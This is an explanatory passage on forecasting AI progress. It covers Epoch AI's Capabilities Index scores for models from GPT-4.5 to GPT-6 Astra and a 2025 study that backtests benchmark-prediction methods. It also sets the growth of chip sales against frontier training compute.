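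On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4.5 scores 137, with an interval from 131 to 139, and GPT-5 scores 150, even though GPT-5 probably used less compute. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5 after 13 months and close to that trend. A forecaster who relied on the compute of OpenAI's flagship models would have expected progress to stall in 2025.

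The index also has gaps, because outsiders can't test unreleased models. Its scores for older models are imprecise. For example, Epoch AI gives Llama 3.1 405B an interval from 115 to 131.

Some forecasts don't need compute data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Some predicted scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then used it to predict scores. Release date is a convenient substitute for compute because every released model has one, but forecasts based on it can't predict the effect of a sudden change in training spending.

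Forecasts of electricity demand, cost or the reach of a compute threshold still need physical quantities, such as chip sales, which developers can't easily conceal. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, half the rate of frontier training compute. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of new chips would have to double each year, reaching eight times its current level after three years. Longer runs and better utilisation could slow that increase, but not indefinitely. Anyone who projects growth of 5 times a year far into the future therefore has to explain where the chips will come from.
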